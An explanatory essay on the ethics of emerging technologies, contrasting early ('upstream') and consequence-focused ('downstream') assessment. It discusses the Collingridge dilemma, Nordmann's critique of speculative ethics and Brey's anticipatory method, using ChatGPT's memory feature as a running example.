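# Upstream and downstream ethics of AI: when it is too early to judge concrete consequences

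## What upstream and downstream ethics mean

Upstream ethics is the ethics of a technology early in its development, when its form and uses are still uncertain. Downstream ethics assesses the specific consequences of a concrete technology. Philosophers of technology disagree about how much downstream work anyone can usefully do that early. The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers often settle a design before anyone knows how people will use it.

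In February 2024, for example, OpenAI began testing an option that lets its chatbot ChatGPT carry details about a user from one conversation to the next. *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now* (Metz, 2024) reported that the chatbot might retain such details, such as an avocado allergy, "indefinitely". Before the test began, someone had to decide whether an assistant should keep a lasting memory of its users at all, and on what terms.

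Many questions about that decision had answers on the day the designers made it, including whether users could turn the memory off, read what it held, and remove details drawn from a conversation by deleting the conversation. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT now has a memory*, deleting a conversation in the version OpenAI launched did not remove those details, and users had to delete each memory separately. People could notice this and object to it without forecasting its consequences.

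Other questions could be answered only once people had used the system. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without a request. About 28% contained personal data as European data-protection law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the participants. OpenAI's engineers presumably knew in 2024 that the system would write entries unprompted, since that is a matter of design. They were less likely to know how much of the result would be intimate, and 80 people are still a small sample from which to judge that. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a new memory architecture that updates memories as time passes, according to *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026), so findings about the older design may not carry over.

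### Innovation as a stream

The terms "upstream ethics" and "downstream ethics", in the sense given above, come from Eline de Jong, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam who writes on the ethics of quantum technology. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, de Jong (2025) describes innovation as a stream. Choices made upstream, during research and early design, affect what happens downstream, once people use the technology. Preventing bad outcomes downstream therefore requires informed decisions upstream.

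She defines upstream ethics by its timing, as any ethical work done while a technology is young, but defines downstream ethics by its subject matter, the particular effects of a particular thing. The same work can therefore be both. For example, an ethicist who weighed up the effect of chatbot memory on divorce proceedings ten years before any chatbot had a memory would have been doing downstream ethics at an upstream point. Critics of "speculative ethics" allege that ethicists make this mistake of examining particular effects too early.

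The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known version of the complaint in 2007, against the ethics of nanotechnology. It is not an objection to upstream ethics as such. De Jong says explicitly that ethics in general cannot come "too early", though a certain kind of detailed question can. Borrowing a phrase from Arie Rip and Haico te Kulve, two scholars of technology assessment, she calls early assessment of consequences "doubly fictional". Neither the technology nor its effects exist yet, so an assessor has to guess what the technology will be and then what people will do with it.

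### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard reason for ethicists not to simply wait comes from David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy in Britain and published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Collingridge began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms, which Croy (1996) sets out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Somebody must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and it must still be possible to change the technology to avoid them.

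The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). De Jong calls the early difficulty a knowledge problem and the late one a power problem.

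Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have altered its design and use, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the damage is well known, but changing course is hard. This is partly because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many, and partly because a dominant design crowds out its rivals. Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, gives the QWERTY keyboard, the VHS tape and the light-water nuclear reactor as examples of such designs, and adds that none was inevitable.

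Collingridge never wrote the dilemma out as a formal argument. Croy does it for him, roughly as follows:

1. People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they unfold.
2. Early prediction fails, because it is unreliable.
3. Late reaction fails, because the technology has become rigid.
4. So the attempt at control fails either way.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Croy objects that the choice between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late is too stark. Many technologies, perhaps most, fall somewhere in between, and predictions about them are reliable to a degree. The electric car of 1990 was new, but its consequences were surely far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Genus and Stirling find a related idea in Collingridge's own work, that experience with similar decisions may help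 people avoid big mistakes even when they have no working knowledge of the technology.

Premise 3 looks too strong as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007), safety engineers tested automobile airbags with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women, before the airbags' mass introduction around 1990. Airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly. Engineers then studied real accidents and substantially reduced both the frequency and the severity of the injuries. They could fix the problem even though they learned of it late, presumably because a manufacturer can redesign an airbag without rebuilding the road system. Collingridge claimed only that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible", and his own remedy was to build technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. On that reading, the dilemma is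 a tendency that is much stronger for some technologies than for others.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Nobody knows the consequences" can mean several things, and the differences matter for what an early assessment can achieve. Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues (2020), in *Back to WHAT?*, a paper on research ethics during the Covid-19 pandemic, separate three conditions:

- **Risk:** the possible outcomes are known, and so are their probabilities.
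- **Strict uncertainty:** the possible outcomes are known, but their probabilities are not.
- **Ignorance:** only some of the possible outcomes are known, and their probabilities are not.

The line between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who drew it in 1921.

An invented example shows what is lost at each step. Suppose a company must choose between a permanent memory for its chatbot and one that expires after a week, and the only uncertainty is whether the stored data will leak. The permanent memory causes 2 units of harm to users if nothing leaks and 10 if something does. The expiring memory causes 4 units without a leak, because losing stored information inconveniences users, and 6 with one. If the probability of a leak is *p*, the expected harm is 2 + 8*p* for the permanent memory and 4 + 2*p* for the expiring one. The permanent memory is better whenever *p*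 is below one third.

That is a calculation under risk. Without *p*, the company can't do it, but it can still compare worst cases. The worst case is 6 if the memories expire and 10 under the other design, so a cautious company would let them expire. Under ignorance, even this comparison is unreliable. If letting memories expire has a further effect that nobody has thought of, with a harm of 20, the cautious choice was the wrong one, and the company could not have learned this from its table of harms.

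Stirling's real case is the halogenated hydrocarbons, a family of chemicals that seemed inert and benign until scientists belatedly recognised that the chemicals were interfering with the ozone layer. Official assessments had not listed this outcome even as an unlikely risk, although dissenting voices had given early warnings. So a committee can be ignorant in this sense even when other people are not.

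Real decisions rarely fall neatly under one heading. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, strictly speaking, the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones about fair dice and coins. People who treat a real decision as one under risk are choosing to simplify it. With an established technology, engineers can use long experience with a familiar component to infer how often it fails, but for a new type of component they have only experts' estimates.

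Followers of Bayesian decision theory would resist the scheme at a different point. On their view a rational person gives every statement about the world some probability, so uncertainty always reduces to risk. Hansson replies that human minds cannot manage such a web of probabilities. But suppose the Bayesians are right. They can put a number on "something we have not thought of", and that number still gives a designer no hint of what to change. Collingridge held that early decisions about technology are decisions under ignorance, and if so, better estimates of the listed outcomes will not dissolve his knowledge problem. (Decision theorists sometimes say "decision under ignorance" when they merely lack all probabilities, which on the scheme above is strict uncertainty.)

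### How early is early?

To say that a judgement comes too early, we need a measure of how developed the technology is. De Jong uses the technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-level scale that NASA devised and the European Commission uses in its research funding. The nine levels fall into four phases.

| Levels | Phase | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Discovery | Researchers move from fundamental to applied research and produce a proof of concept. By level 3 the technology is scientifically feasible. |
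| 4–6 | Development | Engineers test the technology, validate it and demonstrate a prototype. By level 6 it is technically feasible and reliable. |
| 7–8 | Demonstration | Developers show the technology working in its operational environment and finalise it. At level 8 it is technically and commercially ready. |
| 9 | Deployment | Producers scale the technology up and bring it to market. |

De Jong counts a technology as emerging at levels 1 to 6. Above level 6, it may still be new, but she no longer counts it as emerging. As a rule of thumb, she pairs the scale with ethics readiness, meaning how much detailed ethical scrutiny a technology can support.

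The TRL scale measures whether a technology works, not how much experience people have had using it. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when there is only limited operational experience with it. By this definition, Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Experience can also be uneven within a single technology. In more than fifty years of nuclear power, engineers have learned a great deal about running reactors but very little about storing waste for 10,000 years. ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 was high on the TRL scale, since OpenAI was already testing it with members of the public, but it was still very experimental in van de Poel's sense. A high readiness level is therefore weak evidence that a technology's consequences can already be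 observed.

### Outcomes-oriented ethics and consequentialism

De Jong uses the term "outcomes-oriented ethics" for methods that judge a technology by its expected consequences. She writes that for AI, such methods would examine design choices in models, potential uses and their direct effects, and perhaps indirect effects such as deskilling or the loss of privacy. She contrasts them with meaning-oriented ethics, which examines the visions and promises that surround a technology, and she treats the two as ends of a spectrum.

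De Jong rightly distinguishes being "outcomes-oriented" from consequentialism, the moral theory on which outcomes are the only thing that ultimately matters. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be profiled without their agreement, whatever good the profiling might do, is not a consequentialist. But if she wants to know whether a chatbot's memory will in practice build up profiles, she is asking about outcomes, and Zannettou's figures are as useful to her as to any utilitarian. She still faces the knowledge problem. Consequentialists also need not favor early forecasts, since they may think that bad forecasts do more harm than good.

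### Two other uses of the same words

Writers on AI also use "upstream" and "downstream" for places in a supply chain. Developers build software from parts that other people have made. *Thinking Upstream* (Widder and Wong, 2023) argues that AI ethics should look up the chain to those people, such as the Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering traumatic content for ChatGPT. It also describes interviews in which developers high in the chain thought their work was too general-purpose to need ethical scrutiny, while developers lower down felt unequipped to fix the flaws they inherited, which the paper calls "ethical debt".

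The workers' wages were a fact about the present, and finding them out took reporting rather than foresight. The two vocabularies can give the same activity opposite labels. Widder and Wong remark that ethical design work on AI often "thinks downstream", because it uses scenarios and design fiction to imagine harms in deployment. When the system is still at an early stage, such work is upstream ethics in de Jong's sense.

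The terms can also distinguish general norms from specific cases. In *Upstream Ethics*, Veryard (2019) uses upstream ethics to mean setting general norms (principles, standards, laws, training and certification). Downstream ethics means judging a specific case, which includes applying those norms to it and auditing whether people comply. Veryard concedes that usage in the literature is inconsistent, and his own differs from de Jong's. He uses "early downstream" for attention to ethical questions at the start of a particular project, which de Jong would call upstream. A privacy statute passed decades after databases became common is upstream ethics for Veryard, but de Jong would place it far downstream.

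## The case that judging consequences early is premature

In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto warned that the science of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, was advancing faster than the study of its ethics. Philosophers and social scientists responded, and six years later they had produced a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, by the count of Nordmann and Rip (2009) in *Mind the gap revisited*. Nordmann and Rip complained that ethicists were now ahead of the science, discussing devices that could read thoughts while saying little about the less dramatic work already under way.

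*The Historical Development of Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes how ethicists of technology mostly reacted to mature technologies until the late 2000s, then turned increasingly to emerging ones, of which nanotechnology was only one example. The critics of speculative ethics, their name for ethical debate about technologies that rests on many untested assumptions, were therefore arguing against the direction of their own field.

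Debates about new technologies also tend to start from consequences. Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip reviewed such debates in 2007 and found that people call a new technology desirable or undesirable "because its consequences are desirable, or not", a line that de Jong quotes. Typically a promoter promises a benefit, and a critic who wants to be heard has to argue about consequences too. The critic can say that the promised effect won't happen, that its drawbacks will outweigh it, or that it is no benefit at all. Some deaf people, who have a language and culture of their own, said the last of these about cochlear implants. Appeals to rights, fairness or the good life usually come later. Both sides therefore need forecasts before anyone can make good ones, so the objection that it is too early to judge consequences applies to enthusiasts and opponents alike.

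### Foreshortening the conditional

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a slide from "if this becomes possible" to treating the possibility as a present issue that demands action. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional. His clearest example is life extension. He grants that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But some advocates suggest that anyone who questions the research today is already complicit in killing. That would follow only if the treatment were on its way, which nobody has shown.

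He finds the same pattern in the claims that if engineers learn to build objects molecule by molecule within 20 to 50 years, we must prepare our economies for abundance, and that if machines come to act more independently, we must rewrite criminal codes to hold them responsible. Some of these examples, especially AI, look much less remote now than they did in 2007, but Nordmann objected to the reasoning, which can be bad even if its conclusion turns out to be true.

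Nordmann also lists the rhetorical moves that make the slide easy to miss, such as extrapolating a growth curve. In 2002 paralysed patients with implanted electrodes could spell out words on a screen at 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they had reached 40 bits, or five letters, a minute. The draft minutes of a workshop inferred that, at a similar rate of progress, such devices might match natural speech by 2020. But almost any forecast can be drawn from two data points. If the patients had gained the same number of bits every year, they would have reached 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. If their speed had kept growing by the same factor, they would have reached about 1.4 million bits a minute, far faster than anyone can talk.

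Nordmann himself doubts that there was any trend to extend, because operating a device by concentrating hard is not obviously an early stage of transmitting thoughts. Thoughts have content, and he saw no clear progress towards finding that content in the brain. Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, inspires most such curves. Nordmann adds that it held partly because the chip industry used it as a plan, and there is no such plan for technology in general.

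Another move is to liken the new technology to familiar ones. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan remarked that farming, plumbing, clothes and transport are all attempts to transcend human nature, which makes radical human enhancement sound like more of the same. Nordmann replies that those technologies adapted the world to people, who kept their limits. Someone who takes off her glasses, for example, sees badly again. This distinction is hard to apply in every case. A vaccine changes the body for years, yet Nordmann groups it with glasses, and he concedes that readers will produce counter-examples. But he doesn't really need the distinction, because even if enhancement were just like plumbing, that would not be evidence that it is coming.

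The last move is to reverse the burden of proof. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord argued in 2006 that much opposition to enhancing human intelligence may come from status quo bias, an unjustified preference for how things are. Under the test they proposed, someone who opposes both lowering and raising intelligence apparently thinks the present level is best, and ought to explain why. Nordmann objects that people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future now have to justify themselves, while anyone who wants action on global warming has to provide evidence.

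Nordmann makes the same charge against Bostrom's remark that it is a big assumption to suppose there will be no human-level AI by 2050. He takes Bostrom to infer from a lack of certainty that both outcomes are equally probable. Here Nordmann overreaches, because Bostrom concludes only that it is important to consider the possibility of human-level AI by then, and a fairly modest probability is enough for that.

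Nordmann's main contrasting example is global warming. "If current warming continues, the Netherlands will be under water within decades" has the same grammatical form as the sentences he attacks. But people responded by asking whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, which are questions about the past and the present, instead of opening a debate on the ethics of life under water. The forecast also doesn't depend on any new capability or scientific breakthrough.

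This suggests asking whether the "if" needs a breakthrough or only the continuation of a trend that people can already measure. Reading minds in 2007 needed several breakthroughs, while giving a chatbot a memory in 2024 needed none. An ethicist who assessed chatbot memory in January 2024 would therefore have passed Nordmann's test, even though the product did not yet exist.

### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

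Nordmann objects even when an ethicist avoids the slide and says clearly that her scenario is remote, because ethical concern is scarce and she is using it in the wrong place. Nordmann and Rip describe this as an opportunity cost. The editors of a book on nanoethics had argued that raising an irrelevant concern is less harmful than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answer that this comparison leaves out what else the ethicists could have done with their time.

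Nordmann and Rip give two examples of what ethicists may have missed. While ethicists discussed the privacy of thoughts, surgeons were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes act directly on the brain. It can greatly help people with Parkinson's disease, but doctors can also use it to alter moods and even personalities, and nanoethicists mostly overlooked this. In medicine, ethicists worried that new tests would reveal diseases nobody could treat. Nordmann and Rip thought ethicists should first have asked whether the tests would reveal diseases at all, since more data don't help a doctor until someone has established what causes what. Meanwhile, the remote monitoring of patients received little attention, though it was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

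In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* (2014), Nordmann adds the example of fracking, the extraction of gas and oil by fracturing rock. The idea was old, but it surprised policymakers because they expected future energy to come from the latest science.

Nordmann and Rip also argue that ethicists who discuss a promised technology make the promise more credible. They observe that the most visionary promoters are the first to call for ethical debate. They add that frightening visions can cast suspicion on ordinary, unrelated research. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar reports that AI ethicists now hear much the same criticism, though he goes on to defend early assessment.

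In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published some evidence that people who encountered apocalyptic warnings about AI remained aware of its present harms. This counts against the idea that the public has a fixed stock of worry, so that worrying about the distant future leaves less worry for today. It is weaker evidence about ethicists and their funders, because a philosopher who spends a year on mind-reading has not spent that year on deep-brain stimulation.

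Nordmann and Rip do not measure the displacement, however. They name neglected topics, but they don't show that the people who wrote the futuristic papers would otherwise have written about those topics. Some of them might have written nothing on nanotechnology. An argument from opportunity cost can show only that people are doing too much of something, not that they should stop entirely, and Nordmann and Rip themselves ask for "less speculation".

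### No standpoint from which to judge

Nordmann's remaining argument would apply even if forecasting were perfect. In 2014 he distinguished two senses of "the future". In the trivial sense, it is the next moment in the world as we know it. Firefighters train for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power station, and learner drivers watch for a child running after a ball, because similar things have happened before. Rising sea levels are also part of the future in this sense. In the non-trivial sense, the future is a world that a new capability, such as reading minds, has made different from ours.

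The people in that different world will be different too. They will have fitted the technology into their lives and adjusted their values to it, much as many societies came to accept the contraceptive pill after condemning it. Nordmann says it is paternalistic to judge their technology by our values. We can't judge it by their values either, because we can't imagine having become them.

In 2007 he had considered three alternatives and rejected each. We could appeal to a fixed human nature, but history makes that implausible. We could take the present as our standard, but the question assumes that the present has gone. Or we could approve whatever future people turn out to want, but then we would no longer be doing ethics.

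This seems to be the weakest of his arguments, at least as a general one. It has some force against judgments about ways of life, such as whether it would be sad to let a machine remember one's childhood, but much less against judgments about death, injury or coercion. People's values have changed a great deal since Roman times, but they still don't want to be poisoned by lead in their drinking water. Later approval also doesn't always show that a technology is good. If a technology makes people content to be watched all day, their contentment may be part of what is wrong with it.

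The charge of paternalism is doubtful too. A paternalist overrides someone's choice for that person's own good, and people who do not exist yet have made no choices. Whoever decides today whether to build the technology will shape future people's lives either way, even if they decline to judge the consequences.

### The argument in steps

Leaving aside the argument about standpoint, which needs premises of its own, the critics' case runs roughly like this:

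1. Ethicists should judge a technology by its consequences only if they have good reason to expect those consequences.
2. The consequences of an emerging technology depend on a chain of discoveries, design choices and social responses that have not happened yet.
3. When consequences depend on such a chain, nobody has good reason to expect them.
4. Ethicists who study consequences that nobody has good reason to expect neglect present developments that need their attention.
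5. So judging an emerging technology by its consequences is premature, and it does harm.

Premise 2 roughly describes what an emerging technology is. Premise 4 is plausible as a tendency, though nobody has measured how strong it is. Some people would reject premise 1 when the stakes are very large, arguing that even an improbable catastrophe deserves some thought. But for ordinary technologies, the argument depends mainly on premise 3, the step from "this depends on many things" to "we have no reason to expect it".

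### One scenario and many

Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, comes closest to defending that step. He says it is quite plausible that in a world where the police could read minds, they would arrest people before any crime took place. But anyone who forecasts this also has to say how plausible it is that our world will become such a world. One judgement of plausibility then depends on another, and Nordmann thinks nobody can settle the combined question.

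He puts no figures on this, but invented ones show why he has a point. Suppose an ethicist in 2007 fears that employers will one day scan the thoughts of job applicants. Five things have to happen, and each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have already occurred:

- Scientists learn to decode thoughts from brain activity (0.5).
- Engineers build a scanner that works outside the laboratory (0.4).
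- Manufacturers get the price low enough for ordinary buyers (0.5).
- Employers want to use it on applicants (0.3).
- The law lets them (0.5).

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5%. No single step looks far-fetched, so the whole story can sound likely when someone tells it well. Small changes in the guesses also change the result a lot. Raising every guess by 0.1 gives 4.3%, and lowering every guess by 0.1 gives 0.4%.

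A defender of early assessment can accept all this and reply that the ethicist cares mainly about the privacy of thoughts, and that employers are only one threat to it. Insurers, police forces, schools, advertisers and jealous spouses might also want a scanner. Suppose there are forty independent routes to the same kind of harm, each with a probability of 1.5%. The chance that none of them happens is 0.985^40, or about 55%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 45%.

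If that is right, premise 3 is false as it stands. We can have good reason to expect a kind of harm without having good reason to expect any particular version of it. A fire insurer, for example, doesn't know which houses will burn down but is right to expect that some will.

But the routes in this example are not independent, because all forty need scientists to decode thoughts, and if that fails, they all fail. Suppose the shared assumptions hold with probability *q*, and the routes are independent when they hold. Then the chance of at least one harm is *q* × [1 − (1 − 0.015/*q*)⁴⁰], which can never exceed *q*. The table shows how this chance changes as the routes share more of the five assumptions, starting from the top of the list.

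| Assumptions shared | Chance that the shared ones hold | Chance of each route if they do | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.5% | 45% |
| First one | 50% | 3% | 35% |
| First two | 20% | 7.5% | 19% |
| First three | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| First four | 3% | 50% | 3% |
| All five | 1.5% | 100% | 1.5% |

In the mind-reading case the routes plausibly share the first three assumptions, since all of them require a scanner that works and that people can afford. The honest figure is then about 10%. That is well below 45%, though still more than six times the figure for employers alone. (Dependence can also work in the other direction. If the forty routes excluded one another, their probabilities would simply add up, to 60%.)

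So the reply is weak where everything depends on one breakthrough, as in most of Nordmann's own examples. It is much stronger where the basic capability already exists. For example, a chatbot's memory might expose a user through a hacker, a court order, a careless employee or a partner who picks up the phone, and none of these requires a discovery in neuroscience.

The reply has other limits. An author who wants a large number of routes can split one scenario into forty. The conclusion is also vaguer than the one it replaces. A designer who knows only that privacy will probably suffer somehow doesn't know what to change, unless one measure, such as storing less data, would block many routes at once.

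### What the critics would do instead

Nordmann's alternative is to change the question. In place of "what will the future bring?", he would have ethicists ask why anyone should now accept a particular promise about it. A promise is something people make in the present, so an ethicist can examine it without a forecast. How credible is it? Does it solve a problem that people acknowledge? What does it imply is wrong with the way they live now? If biomedical researchers describe human cells as factories whose broken machinery someone could repair, Nordmann thinks we can question that picture of a human being today, without deciding whether the repairs will ever work. (Vision assessment is the usual name for this kind of inquiry.)

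Nordmann also wanted more scepticism about feasibility. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan is physically possible, but nobody could make one. The physicist Richard Jones, who met Nordmann at a working group on human enhancement, lists some of his proposals in *Against nanoethics*. Nordmann wanted historians and statisticians to check the claim that all technology grows exponentially, a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing is possible, and scientists to say publicly when something is physically possible but not technically feasible. Nordmann and Rip would add that ethicists should discuss particular nanotechnologies, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different problems.

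Nordmann would watch for consequences as they appear and build institutions that adapt quickly. The Collingridge dilemma makes this difficult, because by the time consequences appear, the technology may be hard to change. Nordmann knows this, but he thinks it is hubris to treat the dilemma as solvable, as if assessors could find the right moment to intervene and so control history. He may be right that nobody can control history, but the people who put lead in petrol could have done better without controlling it, and Nordmann says little about how much earlier they could have acted.

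The critics accept a good deal of speculation. Nordmann and Rip agree that ethicists have always used hypothetical cases and have to. Nordmann welcomes thought experiments about enhanced humans, as long as nobody mistakes them for foresight, and sketches of alternative worlds, if they are offered as proposals. When the philosopher Rebecca Roache defended speculative ethics by pointing to thought experiments, Nordmann replied that his criticism does not apply to them because their premises are openly counterfactual.

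Nordmann's most important concession, made in 2014, is that people can anticipate consequences, and judge how likely they are, when the consequences are of a kind we already know. That covers a great deal. An ethicist who warned in 2023 that a chatbot with a long memory would sooner or later reveal something to the wrong person was predicting a familiar sort of accident, and Nordmann would not object to her prediction.

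## The case for judging consequences early

In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann, who argues that ethical concern is scarce and that ethicists should attend first to issues that are current or likely. Her disagreement was about how to allocate that concern, so she did not need to deny that it is scarce. She thinks that ethicists, scientists and others should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable, and she calls the issue of speculation a red herring.

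The two rules can give different answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ethicist has a month to spend on one of two topics. Remote monitoring of patients is 90% likely to cause a problem, and her work would prevent 1 unit of harm if it does. Another device has only a 20% chance of arriving, but her work would prevent 10 units of harm if it arrives. A month on the first topic would prevent 0.9 units of harm on average and a month on the second would prevent 2, so the less likely issue is the better use of her time.

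If Roache is right, nobody can decide what ethicists should attend to without speculating a little. When Nordmann and Rip complain that ethicists discussed mind-reading and neglected deep-brain stimulation, they rely on some view of how likely mind-reading is and how much it would matter. Roache adds that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance, presumably because people often choose research for what it might one day make possible. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* draws on the development of environmental ethics to make the related point that speculation about computing can bring out neglected values and let people raise questions they might otherwise never have voiced.

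Roache's rule seems right but is hard to follow. It requires the probabilities that Nordmann says nobody has, and Roache herself notes that people's sense of how likely a scenario is depends partly on whether they like it and whether it is familiar. It also requires an estimate of how much a month of ethical work would achieve, which is probably even harder to get. So she gives good reason not to rank speculative topics last as a class, but she doesn't show an ethicist how to choose which of them to spend the month on. She also barely addresses Nordmann's argument about standpoint. In a footnote, she mentions his worry that questions about a transformed future are unintelligible, but says only that she has no space to explain why the problem arguably doesn't exist.

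Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, offered a different defence in 2010. He proposed replacing speculative nanoethics with an "explorative philosophy" of nanotechnology, which does not try to prescribe what to do about particular devices. When prediction fails, philosophers can still work out what people mean by a proposal such as human enhancement, what picture of human beings it rests on, and how well supported the forecasts behind it are. In a later chapter, he takes up the last of these tasks, tracing how far ethical conclusions depend on assumptions about the future.

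Such work can keep its value when a forecast turns out wrong. A philosopher who has worked out what separates healing from enhancement can apply the distinction to whatever device arrives. But this kind of work won't help a designer who has to choose between two versions of a chatbot next week.

### Brey's three levels

Philip Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente, wanted a method that could help the designer. *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) begins with two ways of handling uncertainty. An ethicist can restrict herself to issues that will arise however the technology develops. For example, people knew early on that any form of nuclear power would produce radioactive waste. Or she can forecast particular devices and uses, which is less reliable but brings many more issues into view. Brey prefers forecasting, to the extent that forecasts can be reliable,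 and his own method, anticipatory technology ethics, combines the two by working at three levels:

- **Technology:** a collection of related techniques, such as those for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei.
- **Artefact:** the devices and procedures that people develop from those techniques, such as reactors, bombs and smoke detectors.
- **Application:** a particular way of using or configuring an artefact, for a certain purpose, by certain people, in a certain setting.

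To understand the technology itself, the ethicist asks engineers, who Brey thinks can describe both its present techniques and those likely to come. She uses forecasts mainly at the lower two levels, artefacts and applications, where she starts from existing ones and then consults panels of experts, including historians, sociologists and people who know the market. She may even take ideas from science fiction, as long as someone then checks whether they are feasible. She also considers different users, settings and patterns of use to see what else might happen.

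Next she compares these descriptions with a checklist of values to identify ethical issues. Brey groups the values under harms, rights, justice, and well-being and the common good. She has to turn each value into conditions that someone could check. For instance, if privacy is the right to control access to information about oneself, she asks whether the system would give people that control. Any checklist leaves things out (few would include rights for robots), so she also reads the literature and draws on the moral intuitions of the people affected, or on her own.

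She evaluates the issues only after that, asking how serious each one is, how likely it is to matter in society, and where the values conflict. The results can go to designers or policymakers, or help settle who is responsible for what.

### Chatbot memory at the three levels

Suppose a team had applied the method to chatbot memory in 2023. At the technology level, engineers could have told them that any version must store information about users and feed it back to the model later. The team could have identified a privacy question from that fact alone, without a forecast.

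At the artefact level, the team would have considered a general assistant with a memory and asked whether users could see, refuse and delete what it stored. If they had seen the design, they could have noticed that deleting a conversation would not delete the memories drawn from it. Otherwise, they would have had to guess, though it was plausible that some developer would build it that way.

At the application level, they would have imagined particular users, such as a couple who share a laptop, a teenager who confides in the chatbot, or an employee with a work account. They would have relied most on forecasts at this level, because figures like Zannettou's did not exist yet.

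In the evaluation, the team would have had to weigh privacy against other values, since someone with a chronic illness may be glad not to explain it again every morning. The team might have recommended that the assistant ask before storing anything about health, which would protect privacy but add some interruptions.

The issues are no less important at the lower levels, though the team's forecasts are less reliable there. Brey warns that the specific issues may matter more than the fundamental ones, and thinks this is probably true of nuclear technology, where weapons raise graver questions than nuclear techniques in general. An ethicist who stays at the top level because it is safer may therefore miss the most important issues.

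Jansen, Brey and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical Analysis of AI and Robotics Technologies*, applied the three levels to AI, looking twenty years ahead. They covered seven kinds of AI product and thirteen areas of application. For "intelligent agents", programs that pursue goals autonomously, they listed issues including privacy, user autonomy, trust, and moral responsibility and liability. The list is sensible, but most of it would fit almost any software that acts for someone. Jansen and colleagues deliberately left recommendations to a later report, so a developer would have learned from this one which issues to examine, but not what to change.

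### Likely futures and plausible futures

By 2017 Brey had become more cautious about forecasting. In *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (Brey, 2017), he admits that foresight studies have often been "completely off", and that nobody had yet tested the current methods thoroughly. He thinks these methods work better over one to five years than over thirty. If several firms are developing household robots that store personal information, people can predict new risks to privacy with some confidence. They probably can't know whether there will be conscious, superhumanly intelligent robots within thirty years. He also notes that most analysts have stopped trying to predict a single future and instead describe several plausible ones, meaning those with a non-negligible chance of happening.

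Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *From speculation to reality*, tried the method on climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality. They found that it relied too heavily on experts, lacked detail about time horizons, and neglected benefits. They also replaced "likely" futures with "plausible" ones, partly because any claim about likelihood raises the question of who is making it. But they count a scenario as plausible if the world it describes is internally consistent. This is a much weaker requirement than Brey's, since a coherent work of fiction could meet it.

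Scenarios meant to get people talking about what they value may only need to be internally coherent. Deciding what to build requires more, because a coherent scenario can have no real chance of coming true. An ethicist who settles for coherence becomes more open to Nordmann's objection.

### Six methods and their weaknesses

Brey's is one of several such methods. Floridi and Strait (2020) reviewed six approaches in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, with technology companies in mind, and found weaknesses in all of them.

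| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi and prediction markets | Experts answer questions anonymously in rounds until they largely agree, or people bet on outcomes. | Participants may not understand the technology, and companies don't want to reveal it to them. |
| Technology assessment | Experts, the public or both study a technology's likely effects, sometimes throughout its development. | It is slow, and better at building values into a product than at foreseeing problems. |
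| Ethical technology assessment | Ethicists hold a continuing dialogue with developers, guided by nine areas of concern. | Insiders may miss a problem that is obvious to outsiders. |
| Techno-ethical scenarios | Writers imagine how a technology and people's morals will change each other. | It describes the controversies people will have, not the ones they ought to have. |
| ETICA | Researchers collect issues from existing publications and rank them. | Nobody checks each source, and the advice tends to be too general to act on. |
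| Anticipatory technology ethics | Brey's three levels. | It takes a lot of time, and gives little guidance on where to find material. |

A company can't use any of the six methods to decide which ethical theory to start from. The methods also leave out who is building the product, although a dating app from Facebook raises questions about Facebook's other data that the same app from a small company would not. And they require time and openness, which conflicts with companies' desire for speed and secrecy. Floridi and Strait doubt that any method can fully overcome this conflict.

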